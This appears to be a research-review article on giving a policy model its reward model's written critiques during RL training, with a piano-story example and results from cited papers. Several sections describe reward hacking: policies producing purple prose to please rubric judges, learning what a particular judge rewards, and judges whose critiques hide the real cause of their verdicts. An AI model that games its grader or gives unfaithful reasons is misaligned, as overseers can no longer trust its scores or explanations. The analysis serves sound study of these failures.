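# Should a policy model see the critiques its reward model writes?

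## What does it mean for a policy to see its reward model's critiques?

Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a language model learns from judgements of its own answers. Researchers call the model being trained the policy. The policy writes answers, and a second system, the reward model, scores them. An optimiser then adjusts the policy's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Early reward models for language returned only a number. Many recent ones are themselves language models that write a critique, a passage on what is right and wrong with the answer, before scoring it.

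The developer can then discard the critique and train the policy on the score alone, which is the simplest choice. Alternatively, the developer can let the policy see the critique, either by putting it in the policy's context (the text it reads before it writes) or by using it as a training target (text it learns to produce).

Suppose a user asks for a short story about a woman who comes home to sell her late father's piano. In the policy's version, the father dies in the second paragraph but telephones in the last scene to ask how much the piano sold for. The reward model scores the story 4 out of 10. Its critique is that the dead father's phone call contradicts the plot, and that the prose needs more sensory detail, such as the smell of the wood or the cold of the keys. Almost any reader would accept the first point, since nothing suggests a ghost story. The second is a matter of taste,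 and another editor might well cut the sensory detail that is already there. The critique makes both points in the same tone, without marking which is an error in the story and which is the reward model's preference.

### Learning from a score

Much of the research on critiques builds on one algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. A single step starts with one prompt, to which the policy writes several answers. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question; for story-writing, which is slower and dearer, Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026), in *POLARIS*, used five, plus one story by a human author as an anchor. The reward model scores every answer in the group. The algorithm then works out how far each answer beats the group's average:

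$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of answer $i$, $G$ is the number of answers, and $A_i$ is the advantage of answer $i$. The optimiser makes the words of an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. A clipping rule limits how far one step can move the policy, and a penalty discourages the policy from drifting far from its starting point.

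Suppose four piano stories score 4, 6, 6 and 8. The mean is 6 and the standard deviation is about 1.4, so the advantages are −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4. The story with the telephoning father scored 4, so the optimiser makes it less likely. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in the story gets the same advantage, so its best sentence is penalised as much as the phone call. The contradiction is separated from the text around it only over many groups, as stories with contradictions keep scoring below the mean.

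Comparing answers within a group also cancels the penalty for any flaw they share equally, because the advantage measures only an answer's value relative to its peers for the same prompt (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). If all four stories bring the father back from the dead and differ only in sensory detail, the contradiction lowers every score by the same amount. Subtracting the mean removes that penalty, so the update reflects only the judge's taste. Dividing by the standard deviation can make this worse by magnifying small differences between near-equal answers. Some versions omit this step. *Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026), for example, subtracts only the mean when training a reward model for stories.

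### Reward models that write before they score

A conventional reward model learns from pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one, and returns a single number. In *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that this number is hard to interpret and wastes the model's language ability. Their reward model writes a critique first, then computes the score from the answer and the critique together. On their benchmarks, this improved accuracy by 3.7% to 7.3% over standard reward models and off-the-shelf language-model judges. Because the critique is an input to the score, it can affect the policy's reward whether or not the policy sees it. For example, if the reward model writes that a story lacks sensory detail, that criticism can lower the score.

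*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts reward models by what they output. Scalar models give a number; semi-scalar models give a critique and a number; generative models give only text, from which a program extracts the number. The paper's own system, DeepSeek-GRM, is generative. Given a question and some answers, it writes principles for judging the answers, then a critique based on those principles, and then a score from 1 to 10 for each answer. The principles and critiques differ between runs, and summing each answer's scores across several runs gives a finer-grained and more reliable total.

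A judge that chooses its own principles can rely heavily on taste. In a preliminary test, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o generate its own principles and apply them to a set of hard chat comparisons. Its accuracy barely changed, at 75.9% with the principles and 76.1% without them. When they kept only principles that had led to correct verdicts, accuracy rose to 77.8%. The smaller Gemma-2-27B gained more, from 59.1% to 68.0%. Better principles therefore make a judge more accurate, but a judge does not reliably produce them unaided.

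*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes how training methods for these models have moved from prompting to fine-tuning and, more recently, to reinforcement learning. Large production systems now use these models too. For tasks whose answers a program cannot check, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes replacing scalar reward models with a generative one that works from a rubric, a written list of criteria. The policy itself serves as that reward model, and reinforcement learning improves its judging along with its writing. This makes the policy and the judge less distinct, since the same weights produce both the piano story and the critique of it.

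*POLARIS* uses a judge that is separate from the policy. The judge is Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial model, and its rubric has sixteen named dimensions and two catch-all terms. Six of the named dimensions add points for qualities such as character depth and scene realisation, and the other ten subtract points for faults such as incoherence, cliché and over-explanation. The judge returns a score on each with textual evidence, and the training code combines the scores with penalties for repetition and wrong length into one reward. The judge cost about $60 for a whole training run.

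### When the score and the quality part ways

None of these judges measures exactly what the developer wants. The score that training raises is the proxy reward; what the score is meant to measure is the true quality. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write the difference between them as a proxy gap,

$$\Delta(x, y) = r^{\star}(x, y) - \tilde{r}(x, y),$$

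where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $r^{\star}$ the true quality and $\tilde{r}$ the proxy reward.

For stories, the gap between a model's judgements and people's is wide. Li and colleagues had professional screenwriters compare more than 4,000 pairs of story continuations, then had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge each pair twice, with the order of the stories swapped. They kept the roughly 1,400 pairs on which both verdicts matched the screenwriters' choice. That is about a third of the pairs, compared with the quarter or so that random guessing would have matched. After training on those examples and others, their reward model agreed with human judgements 68% of the time. That is a usable signal, but it leaves a policy considerable room to score well without writing well.

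Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward without raising true quality. Wang and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which true quality has to fall, but for stories it makes sense to also count changes that leave quality the same. In a case from *POLARIS* close to the piano story, models that Rajendhran and colleagues optimised towards the rubric's positive dimensions produced "systematically purple prose", so the team added a penalty for overwrought language. They also found that short stories could get inflated scores because the judge had fewer sentences to find fault with. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) lists penalties that its method added while a policy trained on creative writing. The one from step 50 targets stories that continue for paragraphs of sentimental reflection after the plot has resolved. Another, from step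 85, targets stories that build a whole society as a transparent allegory for one emotional lesson.

Over-optimisation is the stage of training at which the proxy reward still rises while true quality stalls or falls. The classic measurement is by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they let a large "gold" reward model stand in for true quality, trained smaller proxy models on its preferences, and optimised policies against the proxies. The gold score rose at first and later fell. For reinforcement learning they fitted the curve

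$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $d$ measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point (the square root of a statistical distance called the KL divergence), and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. A little calculus gives a sense of the danger. The curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and is back at zero at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$, so a policy that travels about 2.7 times as far as the best stopping point has lost everything it gained, if the fit holds that far out.

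Those proxies were scalar models, but judges that reason in writing may not hold up better. In a study covered in the survey by Wang and colleagues, generative reward models that reasoned before answering beat those that did not on validation tests, but their lead shrank, and often reversed, once policies trained against them.

### Where a critique can go

A score from 1 to 10 carries at most 3.3 bits of information about a story. In *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) train models to imitate human users and characters. They say that a score of 0.6 conveys almost nothing about why an answer fell short. The critique does explain why, and researchers have found several places to use it. In the table, "in use" means after training, when the policy answers real requests.

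| What the developer does with the critique | Does the policy read the words? | Do its weights change? | Is the critique available in use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard it after scoring | No | Yes, through the score | No |
| Place it in the policy's context for a revision | Yes | Only if the developer also trains on the attempts | Only if a critic runs alongside the policy |
| Distil it into the policy's first attempts | Yes, during training | Yes | No |
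| Have the policy predict it | Yes, as text to reproduce | Yes | No, though the policy can write its own |
| Convert it into token-level rewards | No | Yes | No |
| Give it to a prompt optimiser | No, but the policy reads the resulting prompt | No | No, but the resulting prompt remains |
| Give it only to the reward model | No | Yes, through a changed score | No |

Ordinary GRPO with a judge that reasons in writing discards the judge's critique. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), which describes the training of a large model at the e-commerce company Shopee, gives an extreme case. The reward model reasons at length about how an answer compares with a reference answer, but the policy receives only a 1 if its answer is as good or better and a 0 if it is worse.

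The most literal way to show a policy a critique is to put it in the policy's context. In the procedure Song, Chen and colleagues describe in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026), the policy writes a first attempt, a judge comments on it, and the software appends both to the prompt. The policy then writes a revised attempt, which gets its own reward based on the original request. In their template for mathematics and logic, they instruct the policy to write a fresh solution and not to mention the critique. In the piano story, the policy could use the critique to remove the dead father's call and add the sensory detail the judge wants. A policy can also read a critique without any change to its weights, as when a chatbot revises a draft on request. If the developer does train the policy, they can use both attempts, as in *Critique-GRPO* (2025), where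 the policy learns from its initial answers and its critique-guided revisions together.

A policy trained this way may still depend on having a critic available, but users mostly want a good story the first time. Sun and colleagues therefore treat the critique as "privileged information", available in training but not in use. Self-distillation trains the policy to produce, without the critique, what it wrote when it had one, while feedback modelling trains it to predict the critique. Both methods aim to retain something from the critique in the policy's weights. That could be a useful habit, such as checking who is alive in the last scene, or a superficial one, such as mentioning furniture polish.

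The remaining options don't show the judge's critiques to the policy. Token-level rewards could penalise the phone call but not the sentences around it. A prompt optimiser would read the critique and rewrite the instructions, perhaps adding a line about keeping the plot consistent. Critiques can also be used only to train a better judge. *EnGRICH* (2026) teaches a reward model what well-grounded critiques focus on, using human critiques for a small share of its examples and only preference labels for the rest.

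A "no" in the table's second column does not mean that the policy is protected from its judge's preferences. If a judge gives higher scores to stories with sensory detail, GRPO will push the policy towards sensory detail even if the policy never reads a critique. Reading the critiques lets the policy learn faster and more precisely, both that the father cannot telephone and that this judge rewards sensory detail. For each route, we therefore need to find out how much it improves the work and how much it teaches the policy about its evaluator.

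## How does a model learn from critiques it will not have in use?

A critique can help the policy fix a draft, but users mostly get first attempts, written without a critique. Training therefore has to build what the policy learns from critiques into its weights, so that it can write better first attempts with no critique in its context. The best evidence that this works comes from puzzles and mathematics, where a program checks the answer, while the evidence from stories is harder to interpret.

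### How little a score tells

Song and colleagues put a number on how slowly a model learns from scores alone. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and the policy is right a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the time. Each attempt gives a noisy estimate of which way to move the weights. Along any one direction, the estimate is $Z = R \times s$, where $R$ is the reward and $s$ measures how much a step in that direction would raise the answer's probability. Wrong answers contribute zero, so the averages of $Z$ and of $Z^2$ both shrink in proportion to $\varepsilon$. The ratio of signal to noise is then

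$$\frac{|\mathbb{E}[Z]|}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[Z^2]}} = \sqrt{\varepsilon}\cdot\frac{|\mathbb{E}[s \mid \text{right}]|}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[s^2 \mid \text{right}]}} \le \sqrt{\varepsilon}.$$

The number of attempts needed to learn even whether to step forwards or backwards grows with the inverse square of this ratio, so it is at least on the order of $1/\varepsilon$.

Their policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, initially solved 5.8% of Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which the solver works out from five people's statements who always lies and who always tells the truth, so $1/\varepsilon$ was about 17. It initially solved 0.1% of Binary Matrix puzzles, which ask for each cell's distance to the nearest zero in a small grid, so $1/\varepsilon$ was about a thousand. GRPO also learns nothing from a group of answers that all get the same score. If every puzzle within each task were equally hard, 62% of groups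 of eight answers would contain no right answer on Knights and Knaves, and 99% on Binary Matrix.

A critique makes those failures useful. In a third puzzle, Shortest Path, the policy must find a route through a grid with obstacles. Under ordinary GRPO, it got stuck answering "infeasible" for every grid. When it gave that answer in a run with critiques, the critic pointed out that one move down was open, and the policy found the route in its revised attempt.

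The argument is weaker for stories because the bound assumes that every failure scores zero. A judge scoring stories from 1 to 10 will nearly always give some stories in a group different scores. But the score doesn't identify which parts of a story raised or lowered it, since GRPO gives every token in the story the same advantage.

### Imitating the repaired answer

*Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2022) describes an early method for learning from written human criticism, applied to summarization. The model drafted a summary and a person commented on it. The model then read both and wrote several refinements. A program picked the refinement most similar to the comment, on the theory that this refinement used the most advice. Finally, fine-tuning made the model more likely to write that refinement from the source text alone, without the draft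 or the comment.

With only 100 human comments, this method trained a GPT-3 model to write summaries at roughly human level. In synthetic tests, though, only the largest model (175 billion parameters) reliably followed the comments. In follow-up work in 2023, the same group named the method Imitation learning from Language Feedback and used it to raise a code model's rate of correct programs by ten percentage points. A journal article, *Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, followed in 2024.

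Most later methods keep the last step, training on the repaired answer without the comment. But a policy trained by imitation learns only from revisions that turned out well. Song and colleagues show that this approach is a special case of their own method in which bad revisions have zero weight. In their tests, it did worse than versions that also push the policy away from bad revisions.

### Training first attempts on revised ones

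Song and colleagues call their two-turn procedure RL from Text Feedback. If the first attempt is right, the exchange stops. The obvious way to train on it is to run GRPO on the sum of the rewards for the first and revised attempts.

That mostly teaches the policy to revise. On Knights and Knaves, revised attempts reached 63.6%, but first attempts reached 35.2%, slightly below the 37.3% from ordinary GRPO without critiques. The summed reward does not require the policy to do well without the critic. The sum could still be computed if the critic wrote gibberish, and the policy could then learn to ignore the critic.

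Self-distillation aims at the first attempt directly. Its update is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_1 \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x_1)}\big[A(y_1)\,\nabla \log \pi(y_1 \mid x_0)\big],$$

where $x_0$ is the original prompt, $x_1$ is that prompt with the first attempt and the critique added, $y_1$ is the revised attempt and $A$ is its advantage. The policy writes $y_1$ while looking at $x_1$, but the optimiser changes how likely $y_1$ is given $x_0$. For the piano story, the policy reads that the father cannot telephone, writes a version without the call, and then learns to write that version from the bare request.

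This gradient is biased. An unbiased estimate would weight each revised attempt by the ratio of its probability without the critique to its probability with it. On AIME24, a set of 30 contest problems, the two probabilities typically differed by a factor of about $e^{142}$, or more than $10^{61}$, and weights that extreme make the estimate too noisy to be useful. Song and colleagues dropped the ratio and accepted the bias. Training was steadier and the results were better than with two methods that capped the ratio. However, dropping the ratio also means that the optimiser pulls the policy towards answers it would almost never have written without the critique.

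The other design choice is what to subtract from the revised attempt's reward. GRPO's habit would be to subtract the mean of the revised attempts, which fails when the critiques work well. If $N$ revised attempts each succeed with probability $p$, they all get the same score with probability

$$p^N + (1-p)^N.$$

If each of eight revised attempts succeeds 95% of the time, all eight succeed in about 66% of groups. Every advantage in those groups is zero, so the first attempt gets no training signal, even though the policy has a near-perfect example to copy. In most of the remaining groups, seven of the eight succeed, and each success gets an advantage of only 0.125.

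Song and colleagues subtract the mean of the *first* attempts instead. If three of the eight first attempts were right, the mean is 0.375, so each successful revision has an advantage of 0.625 and each failed one −0.375, regardless of how the other revisions did. The updates shrink only as the first attempts become reliable. Song and colleagues also considered comparing each revision with its own first attempt, but that is noisier and discards every case in which both succeed.

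### Predicting the critique

Their second method, feedback modelling, uses ordinary reinforcement learning on the revised attempts and adds a separate task. The policy reads a prompt $x$ and its answer $y$, and learns to predict the critique $c$ the critic wrote. This adds the usual loss for predicting text, $-\log \pi(c \mid x, y)$, which they weighted by 0.2 in their runs.

It isn't obvious why predicting criticism should make anyone better at logic puzzles. Song and colleagues offer an explanation based on a simplified model of early training. When successes are rare, the reward pushes the weights in only a few directions, and some directions that matter for the task hardly move. Critiques vary with the mistake, so predicting them pushes on those neglected directions too. To predict that the critic will object to a circular inference, the policy needs some internal representation of circularity,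 and it can use the same representation when it writes. The theorem establishes that the weights move in the neglected directions, not that the answers improve. For that we have to look at the experiments. (A policy that predicts critiques can also write its own in use, which raises separate questions.)

### Results where a program checks the answer

The critic in all these experiments was Qwen3-235B, which is far larger than the 8-billion-parameter policy. The table shows the percentage of first attempts that were correct without a critique.

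| Task | Untrained | GRPO | GRPO on both attempts | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Shortest Path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| MATH500, after training on DAPO | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| MATH500, after training on DeepMath | 37.6 | 55.8 | 57.8 | 59.8 | 63.6 |
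| AIME24, after training on DAPO | 2.5 | 5.8 | 2.5 | 8.8 | 8.3 |

Both methods more than doubled GRPO's score on all three puzzles. Each puzzle had 200 test questions, so sampling error is around three points, much too small to explain the gains. The gains over GRPO were between two and eight points on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and about one question on AIME24. Song and colleagues attribute the difference to the similarity between the puzzles' training and test questions, which the same program generates. The two mathematics training sets, DAPO and DeepMath, are less similar to their tests.

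Training on both attempts raised first-attempt accuracy on Binary Matrix from 12.5% to 95.0%, although it usually does little for first attempts. One plausible reason is that the untrained policy almost never solved this puzzle, so the critiques contributed mainly by helping it reach some correct answers that could be rewarded.

To test whether the explanations mattered, Song and colleagues replaced each critique with a one-sentence verdict of correct or incorrect. Self-distillation did clearly worse on both Knights and Knaves and MATH500. The full critiques also end with a verdict, so the loss must come from removing the explanation. When the researchers trained the policy on both attempts without distillation, the replacement made little difference to first attempts on Knights and Knaves, as expected if the policy was carrying little over from the critiques.

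The critiques sometimes include the solution as well as a diagnosis. In the Shortest Path example, the critique lists every square of the correct route. In an example from DeepMath, it corrects an addition and gives the final answer. Some of the gain may therefore come from an 8-billion-parameter model copying solutions from a 235-billion-parameter one, which is indirect distillation. The experiments don't compare this method with training the policy directly on the critic's own answers.

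### Other ways to carry a critique into the weights

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, do without the revised attempt. In their method, SDPO, the policy writes an answer and then reads it again with feedback $f$ in its context. Each token gets its own advantage:

$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

A token that looks less likely in hindsight gets a negative value. In one example, the request is for a function that returns the numbers from 1 to $n$, and the feedback is "Don't include n." The policy, on rereading, disagrees with only the few characters that made the range run too far. (Text2Grad, which converts critiques into rewards for spans of text, seeks similar precision without a policy that reads the critique.)

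On a set of programming contest problems, SDPO reached 48.8% against 41.2% for GRPO, and matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers. SDPO still beat GRPO when the advantages were averaged over a whole answer, so that every token got the same value, which means the richer feedback helps even without the finer targeting. But the policy has to be good enough to identify its own mistakes, and on a 1.5-billion-parameter model SDPO did worse than GRPO. The feedback in these experiments consisted of runtime errors, failed tests and, if another attempt in the group had found one, a correct solution, rather than a critic's opinion.

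*Critique-GRPO*, which trains on first and revised attempts together, started from a model whose progress under GRPO had stalled. The model repaired about 2% of its failed solutions when told they were wrong, even with the correct answer attached, and about 36% when given a step-by-step critique. The later conference version, *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, reports average accuracy gains across eight reasoning tasks of about 15% to 22% for several Qwen models and 7% for a Llama model.

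*MulFeRL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses critiques only where the score is useless. If some of a group's eight answers are right, the method runs plain GRPO. If all eight are wrong, a critic summarises what went wrong, and the policy writes eight more answers with that summary in a fixed slot inside its reasoning. If the new group is mixed, GRPO can learn from it. If all eight are now right, a separate loss raises the new answers above the old failures. If all eight fail again, the policy gets one more critique and one more try. If that also fails, the method moves on without an update.

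Li and colleagues also reran the methods competing with MulFeRL under the same conditions, with GPT-4o as the critic. The table gives each method's average accuracy over eight tests of mathematics, science and general reasoning, with no critiques provided at test time.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 30.2 | 50.3 |
| GRPO | 39.6 | 61.2 |
| SDPO | 38.8 | 61.5 |
| Feedback modelling | 39.1 | 62.8 |
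| Critique-GRPO | 42.8 | 63.7 |
| MulFeRL | 46.3 | 68.4 |

Only MulFeRL's results are encouraging. SDPO and feedback modelling gained little or nothing over GRPO. Critique-GRPO improved the lower-scoring model by 12.7 points, but GRPO alone improved it by 9.4. MulFeRL's developers ran the comparison and may not have tuned the competing methods as well as their own. They also left out Song and colleagues' self-distillation. Still, the feedback-modelling result is consistent with the modest gains that Song and colleagues got with it on mathematics.

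MulFeRL's result counts against the claim that a policy trained with critiques in context won't improve without them. MulFeRL trains this way when it applies GRPO updates to regenerated answers, yet its unaided answers improved most. This may be because it uses critiques only on problems the policy cannot otherwise solve, as in Binary Matrix.

How much a policy gains from critiques depends heavily on the quality of the critic. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with a 1.7-billion-parameter critic, SDPO, feedback modelling and Critique-GRPO all averaged around 58% on Qwen3-4B, three points below GRPO, which uses no critiques. With a frozen copy of the policy as the critic, MulFeRL reached 65.6% and Critique-GRPO matched GRPO, while SDPO and feedback modelling still scored below it. So a policy can learn from critiques by a model no stronger than itself, but most of these methods need a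 better critic to improve on GRPO.

A quite different approach puts the critique first. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, train what they call a feedback-conditional policy. They collect answers and critiques, then teach the model to write each answer given the prompt *and the critique it went on to receive*. The ideal result of this training is

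$$\pi(y \mid x, c) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; p(c \mid x, y),$$

which takes the original model's answers and favours those likely to earn critique $c$. In use, the developer puts a glowing critique in the prompt and the model writes an answer to match. There is no critic at that point, but there is still a critique, an invented one. A second stage repeats the process on the model's own answers to such prompts.

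On mathematics, this method averaged 38.7% against 38.4% for GRPO, with no scores in the training objective. The model had clearly learned what critiques mean, because on MATH500 it got 68.5% when the prompt contained praise and 17.1% when it contained a scathing review. Its answers scored lower than GRPO's with GPT-5-nano, the judge that supplied GRPO's reward, although they were correct just as often. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that their method avoids reward hacking. That is a reasonable guess, since GRPO's higher scores came with no extra accuracy, but those scores could also reflect clearer explanations, which an accuracy test would miss.

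Natural Language Actor-Critic (Hong, Liu and colleagues, December 2025) trains a language model to describe in words how good an action is and why. It is meant for agents that take many steps. The policy reads these descriptions, writes improved actions, and learns from those actions. Because the critic is part of the system under training rather than an outside model, this approach is closer to self-criticism than to the other methods.

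### Answers that lean on the missing critique

All forms of self-distillation are hazardous because the policy copies answers from a model that had information the policy won't have. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) show how harmful this can be in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* They gave a reasoning model hard mathematics problems with the full solution in its context. Its accuracy rose from 30% to 98%, and its answers shrank from about 13,000 tokens to under 1,900. Words of doubt such as "wait", "perhaps" and "check" fell from 183 per answer to 9.

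They then fine-tuned the model on 800 of these guided answers, all correct. Its score dropped from 54.8% to 20.2% on AIME24 and from 92.2% to 65.5% on MATH500. Fine-tuning on 800 correct answers it had written without help left the scores roughly unchanged. The guided answers taught the model to proceed confidently to a conclusion, which works only for a model that has already seen the solution. SDPO with full solutions had a similar effect, cutting the AIME24 score by about 40%. Reducing the solution to its final write-up made the drop smaller.

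In *One Symptom, Three Levers*, Robert and Qader (2026) review the wider literature on self-distillation in mathematics and find two recurring problems: this reliance on information that will be missing at test time, and collapse, in which the model's range of approaches narrows. They also warn against trusting small tests, because two runs of the same model on a 30-question exam can differ by 15 points. They add that even a random training signal can raise scores on Qwen models. This concern applies to both models in the MulFeRL table, but it can't easily explain why one method beats another on the same model.

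In Kim and colleagues' study, the teacher saw solutions, not critiques. They found that the less the extra context revealed, the less it changed the model's reasoning, so a critique that only identifies a mistake should do less harm than a worked answer. *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) cites evidence that information specific to one problem may not transfer to a model that lacks it. A critique is very specific, since it concerns one answer to one problem.

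Song and colleagues tell the policy not to mention the critique, but its revised attempt can still depend on it, as a Knights and Knaves example in their appendix shows. The critique faults the first attempt's reasoning about several characters. The revised attempt has fourteen steps, including ones for a truth table and a search for contradictions, but carries out neither. It then correctly changes its verdict on two of those characters. The text never mentions the critique, but its own reasoning doesn't explain the new answer. Self-distillation would reward the policy for producing that text without seeing the critique. The policy still learned to solve new puzzles, scoring 80.2% on them, presumably because sound examples outnumbered ones like this.

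The equivalent in the piano story would be a new draft that stresses twice that the telephone in the hall has not rung since the funeral. Only a reader who had seen the first draft would understand why the telephone is there.

### When the critique is a matter of taste

On a puzzle, the checker helps prevent the policy from learning bad advice. If a critique gets the rules wrong and leads the policy to a wrong answer, the revised attempt scores 0, and self-distillation makes the policy less likely to produce it. For a story, the only check is another judgement, so if the judge gives higher scores for sensory detail, the policy will learn to add it along with correcting the plot.

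The other methods filter even less. SDPO computes its advantages from the feedback alone, without a reward to correct them, and Hübotter and colleagues acknowledge that this makes them biased for the purpose of raising the reward. This bias matters little when the feedback is a runtime error. Feedback modelling trains the policy to predict the whole critique, including the remark about the smell of the wood.

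Luo and colleagues saw one such preference reinforce itself during training. Some of the critiques in their prompts praised concise answers. The model wrote shorter answers, the critic approved of their brevity, and training on that approval made the next answers shorter still, until training became unstable. Brevity is a good quality in an answer, but here it came at the expense of the reasoning that hard problems need. When they removed critiques that mentioned length, answers grew longer again.

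To test their methods on writing, Song and colleagues trained models on story prompts from LitBench, then tested them on LitBench and on WritingBench, a set of a thousand tasks that also covers finance, law, education and advertising. Scores run from 1 to 10. Feedback Descent, one of the methods they compared, rewrites the policy's prompt without changing its weights.

| Method | LitBench | WritingBench |
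|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 4.20 | 5.71 |
| GRPO | 6.83 | 5.92 |
| GRPO on both attempts | 6.41 | 6.29 |
| Feedback Descent | 8.25 | 5.30 |
| Self-distillation | 8.80 | 6.71 |
| Feedback modelling | 8.40 | 6.39 |

On LitBench, self-distillation more than doubled the untrained model's score, but neither the paper's main text nor its appendix identifies the grader beyond saying that it was a language model. For WritingBench, the paper names GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, as the judge. If the LitBench grader was Qwen3-235B, which wrote the critiques, then the score of 8.80 measures how highly the policy's own critic rated its writing. The runs also used no penalty for moving away from the starting model, so only the judge's assessments limited how far the policy moved.

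The gain on WritingBench was 1.00 point, compared with 4.60 on LitBench. The difference doesn't measure how much of the improvement was specific to the first judge, because WritingBench also has different tasks, a different rubric for each task and a higher starting score. A model trained on stories might well improve less at writing advertisements, even with the same judge.

The results also don't show that critiques in particular are the problem. GRPO's gain shrank by a larger proportion, from 2.63 points to 0.21, although its policy never read a critique. Feedback Descent, which changes only the prompt, came close to the best LitBench score but did worse than the untrained model on WritingBench. We can't tell from the scores whether its prompt was full of advice about stories or the method had learned what one judge scores highly.

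The WritingBench results do support the claim that the model learned something from the critiques that is useful outside LitBench, at least as judged by GPT-4.1-mini. Measuring how much of the LitBench gain would remain under a different judge would require several judges to grade the same stories, including at least one that had no part in training. People should grade them too, because LitBench's thousands of human preferences cover only existing stories, and no person graded the new ones in this experiment.

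## Does a model that reads critiques learn the task or learn its judge?

A policy trained with critiques can earn higher scores because it writes better stories, or because it has learned what its judge likes. A simple model helps to separate these. Write the judge's score for an answer $y$ as

$$\tilde{r}(y) = r^{\star}(y) + b(y),$$

where $r^{\star}$ is again true quality and the judge's bias $b$ is the proxy gap with its sign reversed, so it is positive when the judge overrates the answer. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the piano story has a true quality of 5 and that the judge takes off a point because the prose is plain. Removing the dead father's phone call adds 3 to the quality. Adding the smell of the wood adds nothing to the quality but moves the bias from −1 to +1.

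| Version of the story | True quality | Judge's bias | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 5 | −1 | 4 |
| Phone call removed | 8 | −1 | 7 |
| Sensory detail added | 5 | +1 | 6 |
| Both changes | 8 | +1 | 9 |

A policy that follows the whole critique raises its score by 5 points but its quality by only 3, so 40% of its apparent progress comes from matching the judge's preferences without improving quality.

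Training on the score alone would favour the same mixture. If these four versions formed a GRPO group, the stories without the phone call would outscore the others by 3 points on average, and the stories with sensory detail would outscore the plain ones by 2. A critique that mentions both faults lets the policy fix both at once without making the mixture worse. The mixture changes only if the critique misrepresents the judge's reasons by emphasizing taste and leaving out the plot, or the reverse.

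A critique also puts the judge's taste into words. From scores, a policy might pick up only a habit of adding sensory detail. After reading the same complaint about hundreds of stories, it might learn that *this judge* rewards sensory detail. The difference would stay invisible until the judge changed. Told that a new judge hates description, a policy with the habit would go on describing the piano, while a policy that tracks its judge would stop. Tracking the judge in this way is reward-seeking, which means conditioning behaviour on what the model believes its grader rewards. (A grader is any process that scores a model's output, including a judge.)

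### Do critiques give the judge's real reasons?

A reward model can pick the better of two answers and still write a flawed critique. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* compares reward models' critiques of paired answers with human critiques of the same pairs. When the model picked the better answer, its critique was flawed 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a specialised reward model with 7 billion parameters. In one example, two answers explain the causes of the French Revolution. The reward model picks the better answer because of its structure and calls both factually correct, although the human critic found historical errors in the worse one.

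A model choosing between two verdicts can easily be right without good reasons, whereas in mathematics bad reasoning seldom leads to the right answer. The percentages may overstate the problem, since the test measures similarity to the human critique and could count a valid point that the person didn't make as a flaw. Still, a policy that receives only the verdict is not affected by a wrong explanation, while one that reads the explanation might reorganise an essay when the real problem is its historical content.

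Critiques can also omit what influenced the verdict. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) attached irrelevant labels to pairs of answers, such as the dates 1950 and 2025, and then swapped the labels. On 100 pairs of LitBench stories, the swap shifted six judges' choices by 9 to 71 percentage points in favour of the "newer" story. Five of the judges mentioned the dates in at most 1% of their written reasons. The sixth, Qwen3-235B, a version of which wrote the critiques in Song and colleagues' experiments, mentioned them in 5%, although its choices shifted by 29 points. On factual questions, it mentioned the dates more than half the time and its choices still shifted by 32 points, so mentioning the dates didn't remove the bias. These judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. An earlier study, *The Silent Judge* (2025), found no acknowledgements.

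This omission can help the policy. If a judge gives longer stories higher scores but its critiques discuss only plot, the policy learns about plot from the critiques and can learn the length bias only from the scores. An unfaithful critique can therefore be more useful for training than a faithful one, provided that its reasons are good. If they are bad, the policy will change parts of the story that were fine.

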